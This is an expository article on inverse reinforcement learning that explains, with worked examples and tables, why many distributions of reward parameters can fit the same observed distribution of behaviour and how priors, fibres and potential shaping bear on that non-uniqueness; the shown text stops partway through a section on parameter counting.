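# Recovering a Distribution of Rewards from a Distribution of Behaviour: Non-Uniqueness and the Role of the Prior

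## What is being inferred, and from what?

A reward function represents what an agent wants by assigning a number to each thing the agent might do. Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns high reward. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from the behaviour. Most work on inverse reinforcement learning concerns a single agent. When many agents pursue different rewards, an observer may want to know how those rewards are distributed, such as what share of commuters care about scenery and how much they care. The evidence is then a distribution of behaviour, and usually many distributions of rewards account for it equally well.

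Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem for one agent. They wanted to use it to teach machines skills by demonstration and to find out what reward a natural system is optimising. The central difficulty, which they called degeneracy, is that the observed behaviour is optimal under a large set of reward functions. They used a heuristic to choose the reward under which the observed behaviour most clearly outperforms the alternatives. By then, economists had been estimating preferences from sequences of choices for more than a decade, under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields and show that their equations are closely related.

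### From rewards to behaviour

Both fields describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability p(s′ | s, a) that action a leads from state s to state s′, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor β between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

Write θ for the reward parameters, the numbers that specify an agent's reward function. There may be two of them or a great many. Rawat and Rust describe a model of the route preferences of Google Maps users that has 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips. The behaviour map G takes reward parameters to the behaviour they produce, y = G(θ). An observer who sees only behaviour learns about θ only through G, so it matters which map the observer assumes. Two are standard, and both use the quantity

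Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ V(s′) p(s′ | s, a),

where the sum runs over next states s′ and V(s′) is the value of carrying on from s′ as well as possible. Q(s, a) is thus what action a is worth once its consequences count too.

Under optimal choice the agent takes the action with the highest Q. This is simple, but it fits real data badly, because people in the same observed situation do different things and a single optimal policy almost always prescribes one action. Under Boltzmann choice, also called softmax or logit choice, better actions are only more likely:

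π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/τ),

with the sum over all available actions b. The number τ sets how noisy the choice is. As τ falls to zero, the agent takes the best action with certainty, and as τ grows, every action becomes equally likely. (For τ above zero the value V inside Q also takes a smoothed form.)

Economists usually assume that each agent chooses optimally but responds to passing influences on the reward that the observer cannot see. If those influences follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the softmax formula follows exactly. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning derive the formula by adding a bonus for randomness to the agent's objective. Rawat and Rust, writing partly as economists, doubt that people care about randomness for its own sake. This disagreement matters less for recovering rewards than it might seem, because both derivations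 give the same choice probabilities.

### Three meanings of a distribution over rewards

A distribution over rewards can describe a population. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) model people who compare the outputs of language models. Each type of person has a parameter vector θ drawn from an unknown population distribution. A distribution can describe manufactured parts in the same way. In *From Displacements to Distributions*, Roper, Hakula and Butler (2024) ask how stiffness is distributed across a set of trommel screens, which are machines that sort minerals or waste by size. Stiffness varies between screens because materials are impure and machining is imperfect, and it would still vary even if an engineer knew the stiffness of each screen exactly.

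A distribution can also describe what an observer knows about one agent. In Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, as *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, the observer starts with a prior p(r) over the agent's reward and uses the demonstrations D to reach a posterior, p(r | D) = p(D | r) p(r) / p(D). Such a distribution differs from one that describes a population in how it should change with more data. Suppose a distribution puts half its weight on "likes scenery" and half on "does not". If it expresses uncertainty about one commuter, watching that commuter choose between a scenic road and an otherwise identical dull one should shift the weight towards one side. If it describes a population that is evenly split, more data should leave the weights unchanged.

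White, Jakeman and colleagues (2024), in *Building Population-Informed Priors for Bayesian Inference Using Data-Consistent Stochastic Inversion*, argue that for engineering models, unlimited population data improves the inferred distribution but does not shrink it to a single value. They also warn that a posterior about one individual may fail to shrink, because even unlimited data may carry no information about some directions in parameter space. A wide distribution is therefore not by itself a sign of a varied population.

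In a third usage, the reward that one agent receives is itself random. Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the examples of a robot handling fragile objects, where the same action in the same state can go well or badly, and of dopamine signals in animals, which vary from trial to trial. This kind of distribution is hard to recover because an agent that maximises expected reward behaves identically under two random rewards with the same mean, however different their spread. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* therefore treats demonstrations as evidence about the mean alone. Wu and colleagues try to recover the rest of the distribution by comparing whole distributions of total reward and by training the imitating policy to give heavy weight to bad outcomes. This adds an assumption about attitudes to risk that the usual behaviour maps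 do not contain.

Population variation is the main subject from here on, though it can occur together with the observer's uncertainty. In *Symmetrized Sinkhorn-Gibbs Inference for Oscillatory Inverse Problems* (2026), for example, each event has its own fixed parameter, drawn from an unknown distribution, and the method estimates both the parameters and the distribution. An observer can also be uncertain about the population distribution and hold a prior over the possible ones. *Identifying Behavioral Types* (2026) notes that the types behind a set of choices may also belong to one decision maker observed repeatedly over time. Occasions then take the place of agents in the population, and the mathematics stays the same.

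Here, "prior" means the distribution of reward parameters across agents that the observer assumes before using the behaviour data. White and colleagues call the corresponding object an "initial" distribution to distinguish it from a belief about one fixed value.

### Pushforwards, fibres and consistent distributions

Take a population whose members each rank three options, A, B and C, and let an agent's reward parameters (θ_A, θ_B, θ_C) be the numbers 2, 1 and 0 in some order. Everyone chooses optimally from the full menu, once. The observer finds that 50% take A, 30% take B and 20% take C. Six rewards are possible but only three behaviours, so each behaviour has two rewards behind it. Two of the ways in which the rewards could be distributed are these:

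| Reward (θ_A, θ_B, θ_C) | Choice | First distribution | Second distribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 1, 0) | A | 50% | 0% |
| (2, 0, 1) | A | 0% | 50% |
| (1, 2, 0) | B | 15% | 15% |
| (0, 2, 1) | B | 15% | 15% |
| (1, 0, 2) | C | 10% | 10% |
| (0, 1, 2) | C | 10% | 10% |

The fibre of a behaviour is the set of all rewards that produce it. The fibre of "takes A" contains (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1). Applying the behaviour map to a distribution of rewards gives a distribution of behaviour, called its pushforward. Here, that means adding up the percentages within each fibre. Both columns have the pushforward 50%, 30%, 20%. They differ only in the conditional distribution on a fibre, which is how the probability of one behaviour is spread among the rewards that produce it.

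The two distributions imply different behaviour in situations the data don't cover. If A is withdrawn, 80% of the population take B under the first distribution and 30% under the second. But the share of agents who like A best is 50% under both, and under every other distribution that fits the data. A quantity is identified if it has the same value under every distribution that fits. If its value varies, as B's share after the withdrawal does, its identified set is the set of values it takes across those distributions.

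The general definitions replace addition with measure. Let μ be a distribution of reward parameters. Its pushforward, written G#μ, gives a set B of behaviours the probability

(G#μ)(B) = μ({θ : G(θ) ∈ B}).

Vadeboncoeur, Girolami and Stuart (2025), in *Efficient Deconvolution in Populational Inverse Problems*, describe sampling from the pushforward G#μ as drawing θ from μ and computing G(θ). If ν is the observed distribution of behaviour, a consistent distribution is any μ with G#μ = ν. The term follows Butler, Jakeman and Wildey (2017), in *A Consistent Bayesian Formulation for Stochastic Inverse Problems Based on Push-forward Measures*, who note that there may be more than one. Li, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Problems over Probability Measure Space*, distinguish cases with exactly one consistent distribution, infinitely many, or none. There is none when the observed behaviour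 includes some that no parameter value produces.

These ideas reached their present form in engineering, where finding a distribution of inputs from a distribution of outputs is called the stochastic inverse problem. Butler, Estep and colleagues (2014), in *A Measure-Theoretic Computational Method for Inverse Sensitivity Problems III*, studied models with fewer outputs than inputs. Their main application used simulated, noisy storm-surge data from Hurricane Katrina to infer the shape of the sea floor along the Louisiana coast. They called fibres "generalized contours", after the lines on a map that join points of equal height. If a hiker reports only an altitude, you know which contour line they are on but not where along it. Similarly, the data determine how much probability each contour carries, but how that probability is spread along the contour must come from an added assumption. Engineers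 still face the problem in this form. For example, *Identification of random material properties as stochastic inversion problem* (2026) uses indirect measurements to infer how the properties of a material vary.

### Two features that always occur together

The running example from now on has two reward parameters and one observed quantity. Each agent repeatedly chooses between two options. One option has two features (a road that is both scenic and quiet, say) and the other has neither. The agent puts weight θ₁ on the first feature and θ₂ on the second, so the option with both is worth θ₁ + θ₂ more. The agents follow Boltzmann choice with τ = 1, and later consequences play no part. The probability of taking the option with both features is then

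P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ₁ + θ₂))),

and the log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)), are

y = θ₁ + θ₂.

Agents with weights (2, 0), (1, 1), (0, 2) and (5, −3) all have y = 2 and all take the scenic, quiet road about 88% of the time. The fibre of y = 2 is the line of all weights that sum to 2. Raising θ₁ and lowering θ₂ by the same amount moves the weights along this line. This is an unidentified direction, meaning a change in the reward parameters that leaves the observed behaviour the same. If the four agents instead chose between a road that is scenic but noisy and one that is neither scenic nor quiet, they would take the scenic one about 88%, 73%, 50% and 99% of the time, respectively.

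Suppose the observer knows the exact distribution of y across agents. This distribution fits a population of agents who care only about scenery, with θ₁ = y and θ₂ = 0. It also fits a population of agents who care about both features equally, with θ₁ = θ₂ = y/2, and infinitely many others. A prior can select one of them.

The example uses ordinary modelling assumptions. Apart from the restriction to two features, it is the preference model of Sun and colleagues, with rewards linear in known features, logistic choice between two options and weights that vary across people. Their analysis also requires the differences between the options on offer to vary in every direction of feature space, whereas in the example the difference is always (1, 1). *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a general test for linear rewards, which is that a direction is unidentified if the optimal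 value, as a function of the parameters, has no curvature along it. The optimal value in the example is log(1 + exp(θ₁ + θ₂)), which curves when the sum of the weights changes and is flat when one weight rises and the other falls by the same amount.

### Choice probabilities and single choices

Knowing the distribution of y is a strong assumption, because y is a probability in another form and nobody observes a probability directly. To estimate it, the observer has to watch the same agent make the same choice many times. For an agent with y = 2, a hundred independent choices give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.3. Experiments often record far fewer choices than that. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) deals with data in which each subject faces only some of the choice problems, and may face them too few times to estimate individual probabilities. In other settings, privacy rules,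 anonymisation or scale leave the observer with only totals, as *Identifying Behavioral Types* points out.

An observer who pools one choice from each agent learns only the population average of P for each pair of options. If every agent has y = 0, half of all choices go to the option with both features. If half the agents have y = 2 and the other half y = −2, the first group chooses that option 88% of the time and the second 12%, so the pooled share is again one half. The observer therefore cannot distinguish indifference from sharp disagreement using this share. It mixes variation between people with variation in the same person's repeated choices, two sources that *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) distinguishes.

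Pooling is routine in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers fit a reward model to people's comparisons of AI outputs. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), the standard procedure fits its reward to a plain average of the annotators' individual choice probabilities. The usual model behind that procedure treats all annotators as sharing one preference. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) observes that annotators may differ in expertise, attention and values, and that ignoring these differences can bias the estimated reward.

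So information is lost in two separate ways. Pooling can hide the distribution of y, but better records of who chose what would recover it. If the two features always vary together, even following every agent for years would not reveal how y is divided between θ₁ and θ₂.

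## Why do many rewards produce the same behaviour?

Behaviour does not determine the reward when features always occur together, or whenever actions have later consequences. Someone who accepts a job may enjoy the work or may want what the job leads to, and the choice looks the same either way. This second ambiguity remains even if the observer follows a single agent for ever, learns its policy exactly, and allows a separate reward for every action in every state.

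### Every reward behind one policy

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the whole fibre for agents that follow Boltzmann choice. They assume that the observer knows the policy π, the transition probabilities, the discount factor β and the noise level τ. For these agents the smoothed value of a state is

V(s) = τ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/τ),

with the sum over actions. Dividing by the sum in the softmax formula is then the same as subtracting V(s) in the exponent, so π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/τ). Taking logarithms, writing out Q and rearranging gives

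r(s, a) = τ log π(a | s) + V(s) − β Σ V(s′) p(s′ | s, a).

The observer knows everything on the right except V, and behaviour puts no restriction on V. Replacing V in the formula with any function v of the state gives a reward that produces exactly the policy π and has v as its value function.

To see why, take the reward that the formula gives for some v, let V be its actual value function, and let g(s) = (V(s) − v(s))/τ. Substituting the reward into the definition of V leaves

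exp(g(s)) = Σ π(a | s) exp(β Σ g(s′) p(s′ | s, a)).

The right-hand side is an average of terms that are each at most exp(β max g). At the state where g is largest, this gives max g ≤ β max g, and since β is below 1, max g cannot be positive. The same reasoning at the state where g is smallest shows that min g cannot be negative. So g is zero everywhere, V equals v, and the softmax formula returns π.

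The fibre of π therefore contains one reward for each function v, and no others. The simplest choice is v = 0, which gives r(s, a) = τ log π(a | s). Every state then has the same value, so the agent gains nothing by reaching one state rather than another. Cao and colleagues note that many inverse reinforcement learning methods implicitly make this choice by treating the demonstrator as short-sighted. This reward fits the policy perfectly, as does every other reward in the fibre.

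Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the economists' version of the model produces the same behaviour from the same reward as this one does, once the noise is on the same scale. The two versions therefore have the same fibres, meaning the same sets of rewards that produce identical behaviour.

### Counting the unidentified directions

In a task with 10 states and 4 actions, the reward consists of 40 numbers. The policy has 4 probabilities in each state, but they must sum to 1, so only 3 are free, which makes 30 free numbers in total. The policy therefore leaves 10 directions of the reward unidentified, one for each state's value v(s).

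With n states and k actions, the reward has nk numbers and the policy has n(k − 1) free numbers, which leaves nk − n(k − 1) = n unidentified directions. Each additional action adds n numbers to both the reward and the policy, so the number of unidentified directions doesn't change. As a share of the reward numbers, it is 1/k, or half with two actions and a quarter with four.

One of the n directions is trivial. If v is the same constant c in every state, the formula adds (1 − β)c to every reward, which only moves the zero point of the scale. The other directions change what the agent appears to want.

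### Potential shaping, in numbers

A commuter is either at home or at the office, and in each period can stay put or move to the other place. Let τ = 1 and β = 0.9. At home, the commuter leaves for the office 80% of the time. At the office, the commuter stays 80% of the time. The last three columns give rewards that all produce this policy:

| Where | Action | Probability | v = 0 in both places | v = 10 in both places | v = 0 at home, 10 at the office |
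| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Home | Stay | 20% | −1.61 | −0.61 | −1.61 |
| Home | Go to the office | 80% | −0.22 | 0.78 | −9.22 |
| Office | Stay | 80% | −0.22 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Office | Go home | 20% | −1.61 | −0.61 | 8.39 |

In the last column, the commuter hates the trip to the office and loves the trip home, yet usually goes in and usually stays. Being at the office is worth 10 because it offers a steady 0.78 per period and the chance to go home later. Going home yields 8.39 but gives up that position. Staying yields 0.78 and keeps a position worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 in the next period, for a total of 9.78. The gap between 9.78 and 8.39 makes staying four times as likely as leaving.

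Compared with the first column, the last one adds −9 for going to the office, 1 for staying there and 10 for going home. For a commuter who starts at home, these changes add up to 0 whatever the commuter does. Going in and coming straight back adds −9 + 0.9 × 10 = 0. Going in and staying there forever adds −9 + 0.9 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = −9 + 9 = 0. For a commuter who starts at the office, every course of action gains 10. In both cases, the differences between courses of action stay the same, so behaviour does too.

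Adding v(s) − β Σ v(s′) p(s′ | s, a) to a reward is called potential shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced it in 1999, writing it with the opposite sign, and proved that it never changes which policies are optimal.

The rewards in the table still represent different preferences, and they can lead to different behaviour in other settings. Suppose the commuter is at the office with one decision left, after which nothing counts. The commuter still stays 80% of the time under the first reward, but goes home more than 99.9% of the time under the last. Cao and colleagues show that a deadline can therefore help an observer identify the reward. The way the policy changes as the deadline approaches can identify the reward up to a constant if the reward is the same in every period, the final payoff is known, and the available actions lead to sufficiently varied patterns of time spent in each state.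 If the reward may differ from period to period, the deadline does not help.

### Outcomes, scale and places never visited

The reward may depend on where the agent ends up, as well as on the state and the action. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows that this creates a further ambiguity, because only the average reward over outcomes affects the choice. Suppose a bus is on time 90% of the time. A passenger who gets 10 from arriving on time and nothing from arriving late expects 9 from boarding. So does a passenger who gets nothing from arriving on time and 90 from arriving late. With 10 states and 4 actions, a reward of this kind has 400 values, but the policy still supplies only 30 numbers.

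Doubling all the rewards changes the behaviour of a softmax agent, but not that of an agent that always takes the best action. In the example of the scenic, quiet road, doubling both weights raises y from 2 to 4 and the probability of taking that road from 88% to 98%. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, changes that preserve the average over outcomes, and multiplication by a positive number. A softmax policy with known τ also rules out the multiplication.

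Noise thus makes behaviour more informative, since how often an agent makes a mistake shows how much reward the mistake loses. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues find the same pattern when people compare pairs of trajectories, but they stress that it depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. The observer must also know τ, because doubling τ and every reward leaves the policy unchanged. Without τ, the observer learns only the ratio of rewards to τ.

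Behaviour also carries no information about rewards in states that the agent cannot reach. If 2 of the 10 states are unreachable, the observer loses 6 of the 30 policy numbers, and the unidentified directions rise from 10 to 16. Eight of these are the rewards in the two unreachable states, which can take any value. The other eight come from potential shaping among the reachable states. A softmax agent takes every action with some probability, so it will eventually visit every state it can reach. This may take a long time, though, and in a finite record a state that the agent almost never visits is little different from one it cannot reach.

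### Agents that never make mistakes

Exactly optimal behaviour narrows down the reward far less. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are only 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 deterministic policies, while the rewards form a continuous 40-dimensional space. Apart from ties, each policy's fibre, the set of rewards that make it optimal, is a 40-dimensional region. A small enough change to any of the 40 reward values therefore leaves the behaviour unchanged, and a change that crosses the region's boundary switches the agent to a different policy.

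Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues describe these regions with inequalities, which can be written in nearly the same form as the formula for softmax agents:

r(s, a) = v(s) − β Σ v(s′) p(s′ | s, a) − δ(s, a).

Here δ(s, a) is the value lost by taking action a instead of the best one. It is zero for the action the agent takes and positive for the other three. The 10 values of v and the 30 positive losses make up the 40 dimensions. For a softmax agent, −τ log π(a | s) takes the place of δ(s, a), so the observer can compute it from the policy. If the agent is optimal, the observer can learn only that the losses are positive.

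Ties occur on the boundaries between regions. A reward of zero everywhere makes all actions equally good and lies on the boundary of every region, so an observer who can't rule out ties can't rule out that the agent is indifferent to everything. This is an extreme case of the degeneracy that Ng and Russell described. Optimal agents also skip many states they could have reached. The rewards in those states can vary widely, as long as entering them remains unattractive.

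### Finding the directions when rewards have features

Most applied models build the reward from features rather than giving every action in every state its own reward. They use r(s, a) = Σ θᵢ φᵢ(s, a), where φᵢ(s, a) is the amount of feature i that the action provides and θᵢ is the agent's weight on it. A change ξ in the weights is unidentified if the reward it adds, Σ ξᵢ φᵢ(s, a), is potential shaping. This condition gives one linear equation for each state and action, with ξ and the potential v as the unknowns. The solutions form the null space of a linear map (the set of inputs it sends to zero), which standard software can compute.

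For the commuter, let the features be arriving at the office, staying there and leaving it. Staying at home has no features, so v must be zero at home. Setting v to 1 at the office gives the direction ξ = (−0.9, 0.1, 1), and every solution is a multiple of it. If the analyst leaves out the third feature, the equation for leaving requires v to be zero at the office too, and no unidentified direction remains. The analyst has learned nothing new about the commuter, but has removed the ambiguity by assuming that nobody likes or dislikes the journey home for its own sake.

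The curvature test from *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* offers another way to find the directions, for softmax agents in tasks with a fixed number of steps. For each step t, let Aₜ be a vector with one entry per feature. The entry is the extra amount of that feature the agent can expect to collect from then on by taking a particular action, compared with choosing as it usually does. The Hessian of the optimal value, which is the matrix that records its curvature in every direction, is

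H(θ) = (1/τ) Σ E[Aₜ Aₜᵀ],

where the sum runs over steps and E averages over the agent's own behaviour. The unidentified directions are exactly the kernel of H, the vectors ξ for which Hξ = 0. The reason is that ξᵀHξ is an average of the squares (ξ · Aₜ)², so it is zero only if no action ever brings more or less than usual of the combination ξ. An agent that cared more about that combination would have no way to show it.

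In the example of the scenic, quiet road, the agent chooses once between the features (1, 1) and (0, 0). If P is the probability that it takes the road, the vector A is (1 − P)(1, 1) when it does and −P(1, 1) when it doesn't. The average of AAᵀ is then P(1 − P) times a two-by-two matrix of ones. Multiplying that matrix by (1, −1), the unidentified direction found earlier, gives zero.

The factor P(1 − P) is 0.25 for an agent with y = 0 and about 0.1 for one with y = 2, but the kernel of H is the same for both. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that, in general, the kernel stays the same as H changes with θ. The fibres are therefore parallel, like the lines θ₁ + θ₂ = 2 and θ₁ + θ₂ = 3. If all agents in a population face the same task, computing the kernel at any single value of θ gives the unidentified directions for every agent.

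The Hessian also shows which directions are identified in theory but barely in practice. Suppose the road's features are (1, 1) on half of the days and (1, 0.9) on the other half. The kernel now contains only the zero vector, so enough data would reveal both weights. But if both of the agent's weights are zero, a hundred choices give a standard error of about 0.14 along the direction in which the weights rise together and about 5.5 along the direction in which one rises as the other falls. A hundred choices therefore barely constrain the difference between the weights.

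### The invariance partition

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues put these cases into a common framework. Let f be any function that turns a reward into data, such as a policy, a set of trajectories or a list of comparisons. The invariance partition of f places two rewards R₁ and R₂ in the same group when f(R₁) = f(R₂). The groups are the fibres, and each reward belongs to exactly one. In the earlier example of six rankings of A, B and C, the partition consists of three pairs. For sequential tasks, the authors describe each partition by the changes to a reward that keep it within its group:

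| What the observer knows | Changes to the reward that the observer cannot detect |
| --- | --- |
| A softmax agent's full policy | Potential shaping; changes that preserve the average over outcomes |
| A softmax agent's trajectories | The same, and any change to transitions the agent cannot reach |
| All of an optimal agent's best actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
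| An optimal agent's trajectories | Any change that keeps the same actions best in the states it visits |

Some researchers apply the softmax formula to ordinary values instead of smoothed ones. This changes the policy that a given reward produces, but Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove that the partition stays the same.

One data source is at least as informative as another if every group in its partition lies inside a group in the other's. Processing data can merge groups but never split them, because anything computed from a policy is identical for two rewards that produce that policy. Only an added assumption or a new kind of observation, such as the same agent's behaviour in a different environment, can separate the two rewards. For some purposes they don't need to be separated, because every reward in the group leads to the same conclusion.

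### Agents that change their minds

All of these results assume exponential discounting, in which a reward t periods away counts βᵗ times as much as an immediate one. Hyperbolic discounting, with weights of 1/(1 + kt) for some positive k, often fits data from experiments on people better. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates the difference with a gym membership. Buying it gives a reward of −1, exercising in the next period gives −16, and enjoying the benefits in the period after gives 30. Going home at any point gives 0 and ends the episode.

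With k = 1, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so buying the membership and using it beats going home. Once the agent has bought it, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home is better. What the agent does depends on how it deals with this inconsistency. A resolute agent sticks to the plan and exercises. A naive agent buys the membership and never uses it. A sophisticated agent foresees this and doesn't buy. The same reward and discounting thus produce three different behaviours, and the observer has to know which kind of agent is acting before inferring anything.

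Skalse and Abate study softmax versions of the naive and sophisticated agents in tasks that are certain to end within a fixed number of steps. They show that the fibre still allows an arbitrary shift in each state, because two rewards produce the same policy when their Q-values differ by an amount that depends only on the state. Under exponential discounting, a simple formula converts this shift in Q-values into a change in the rewards. There is no such formula for these agents, so the observer has to work backwards from the end of the task. The fibre can also have kinks. In the gym example, it bends where the shift in the final state's value becomes large enough to change which plan looks best to a naive agent at the start. A null space describes only flat fibres, so it no longer captures the whole ambiguity.

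The ambiguity can also affect which policy is optimal. Under exponential discounting, all the rewards that fit a softmax agent's policy give the same optimal policy in that environment. Skalse and Abate prove that with other discount functions, in almost every environment, any reward has an alternative that produces the same observed behaviour but a different optimal policy for an exponential discounter. The exception is when the first step of discounting matches the exponential one. A perfect record of how a hyperbolic discounter behaves at the gym is therefore not enough to work out what an exponential discounter with the same tastes would do there.

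## Which reward distributions fit the observed behaviour?

In a population, each agent's reward can lie anywhere on the fibre of that agent's behaviour. In the earlier example with six rankings of A, B and C, let p be the share of agents taking A whose reward is (2, 1, 0) rather than (2, 0, 1). Let q and r be the corresponding shares for the two rewards that lead agents to take B and the two that lead them to take C. Each choice of p, q and r from 0 to 1 gives one distribution consistent with the observed behaviour, and there are no others. The two distributions in the earlier table have p = 1 and p = 0, and both have q = r = 1/2.

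The same structure holds when behaviour varies continuously, although proving it takes more work.

### Splitting a distribution along its fibres

If the log-odds y vary continuously across agents, the probability that an agent has a y of exactly 2 is zero. The usual formula for conditional probability, P(A | B) = P(A and B)/P(B), then fails, because it divides by zero. The disintegration theorem gets round this. In plain words, any distribution of rewards is equivalent to a distribution of behaviour plus, for each behaviour, a distribution on its fibre. To draw an agent from the population, you can first draw a behaviour y and then draw one of the rewards that produce y. In symbols,

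μ(A) = ∫ μ_y(A) dν(y),

where A is any set of rewards, ν is the pushforward G#μ, and μ_y is the conditional distribution on the fibre of y. The distribution μ determines these conditional distributions uniquely, except for behaviours whose total probability is zero. *Ratner's Theorems on Unipotent Flows* gives a version for complete, separable metric spaces, which covers any finite list of reward parameters and any finite list of behavioural quantities.

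The formula also works in reverse, as Butler and colleagues pointed out in their 2017 paper. Given the observed distribution ν, an observer can choose any distribution on each fibre and combine them with the integral. The choice must vary measurably with y for the integral to be defined, but it need not vary continuously. Every agent drawn with behaviour y gets a reward that produces y, so the result has pushforward ν. The consistent distributions are therefore exactly those that can be built this way.

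*Solving Stochastic Inverse Problems using Sigma-Algebras on Contour Maps* (Butler, Estep and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes the probabilities that the data determine from those they leave open. The data determine the probability of any set made up of whole fibres. In the example of the scenic, quiet road, the share of agents with θ₁ + θ₂ above 2 is therefore the same under every consistent distribution. The share with θ₁ above 1 can vary between consistent distributions, because the boundary θ₁ = 1 cuts through every fibre.

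### One solution or infinitely many

Suppose μ₀ and μ₁ are both consistent. Form a new population by taking a fraction t of its agents from μ₁ and the rest from μ₀. Its behaviour has the distribution (1 − t)ν + tν = ν, so the new population is consistent too. The set of solutions is therefore convex, meaning it contains every mixture of any two of its members, and a problem with two solutions has infinitely many. If the average weight on scenery is 0 in one solution and 2 in another, it can take any value in between.

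The solution is unique exactly when almost every observed behaviour could come from only one reward. If a positive share of agents behave in ways that two or more rewards could produce, an analyst can reassign some of them from one such reward to another without changing anything observable. Behaviours that many rewards could produce cause no ambiguity about the population if nobody exhibits them.

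### Solving the two-feature example

For the scenic, quiet road, every pair of weights with θ₁ + θ₂ = y has the form

θ₁ = y/2 + z, θ₂ = y/2 − z.

The number z is half the difference between the weights, and it records where an agent lies along the fibre. The observer knows the distribution of y. The distribution of z can be anything at all, and it can differ from one value of y to the next. If f_Y is the density of y and h(z | y) is the chosen density of z for each y, the density of the weights is

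f(θ₁, θ₂) = f_Y(θ₁ + θ₂) · h((θ₁ − θ₂)/2 | θ₁ + θ₂).

The change from (θ₁, θ₂) to (y, z) preserves area, so there is no correction factor. Marcy and Morrison (2022), in *"Stochastic Inverse Problems" and Changes-of-Variables*, call z an auxiliary variable. They prove that, for smooth maps with independent outputs, every solution with a density arises this way, where the number of auxiliary variables is the number of parameters minus the number of outputs.

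Let y follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. All of these populations then fit the data exactly:

| Population | z | Mean of θ₁ | Mean of θ₂ | Correlation of θ₁ and θ₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone cares only about scenery | y/2 | 2 | 0 | Undefined |
| Everyone cares only about quiet | −y/2 | 0 | 2 | Undefined |
| A random half care only about scenery, the rest only about quiet | y/2 or −y/2, at random | 1 | 1 | −0.67 |
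| Everyone cares equally about both | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Agents with y above 2 care only about scenery, the rest only about quiet | y/2 or −y/2, depending on y | 1.40 | 0.60 | −0.78 |

The correlation is undefined when one of the weights is zero for everyone. The two means must add up to 2, and they do in all five populations, but nothing restricts how that total is split between them. Adding 100 to every agent's z in the fourth population would give means of 101 and −99, and the population would fit the data just as well.

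The covariance of the weights is Var(y)/4 − Var(z). It is positive if agents differ little in how they divide their weight between the features, and negative if they differ a lot. The observer never sees z, so even with perfect data on y, they cannot tell whether people who like scenery more also tend to like quiet more. The populations would behave differently if offered a road that is scenic but noisy.

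Knowing the shape of the reward distribution doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the observer knows that θ₁ and θ₂ are jointly normal. The distribution then has five parameters, namely two means, two variances and a covariance. The data give only two equations, one for the mean of the sum and one for its variance, which leaves three of the five parameters free. Marcy and Morrison work out the general linear case and note that researchers had recognised the problem for two normal parameters and one output by 2011, but that this didn't slow the use of the methods.

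A simple way to simulate a solution is to draw y from the data, draw θ₂ independently from any distribution, and set θ₁ = y − θ₂. Marcy and Morrison call the results "intuitive solutions" and point out that they make some of the parameters independent of the output. Here, that means how often a commuter takes the quiet road carries no information about how much the commuter likes quiet. The covariance of the weights is also −Var(θ₂), so their correlation is negative whenever θ₂ varies. That sign comes from an assumption the analyst can easily make unknowingly by choosing a convenient sampling method.

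An exact fit also doesn't mean that the analyst has found the true distribution. Uy and Grigoriu (2019), in *Specification of additional information for solving stochastic inverse problems*, show this with two independent parameters, each uniform between 0 and 1, whose product is the only output. The fibres are curves along which the product is constant. Uy and Grigoriu computed the exact distribution of the product, then reconstructed the parameters by spreading probability evenly along the length of each curve. The true distribution puts 25% in each quarter of the square of possible parameters. The reconstruction reproduces the distribution of the product exactly, but it put about 29% in each of the two quarters where one parameter is high and the other low, 25% where both are high, and 18% where both are low. Uy and Grigoriu care about this error because an engineer may want to use the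 recovered distribution to predict outputs that nobody has measured.

### Why counting parameters is not enough

A common rule of thumb is that fewer outputs than parameters means infinitely many solutions. Suppose G is a smooth map from n parameters to m outputs and has full rank, meaning that small changes in the parameters can move the outputs in all m directions. Then its fibres, the sets of parameters that give the same outputs, have dimension n − m. Butler and colleagues derive this from the implicit function theorem in their work on contour maps. It agrees with the earlier count for softmax agents, where 40 reward numbers and 30 free policy numbers left 10 unidentified directions.

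Bergstrom, Butler and Wildey (2024), in *A Distributions-Based Approach to Data-Consistent Inversion*, give a physical example. A factory makes metal rods that vary in length and in how quickly heat spreads through them. One sensor measures the temperature at a fixed point on each rod at a fixed time. There are two parameters and one output, so each temperature corresponds to a curve of possible rods.

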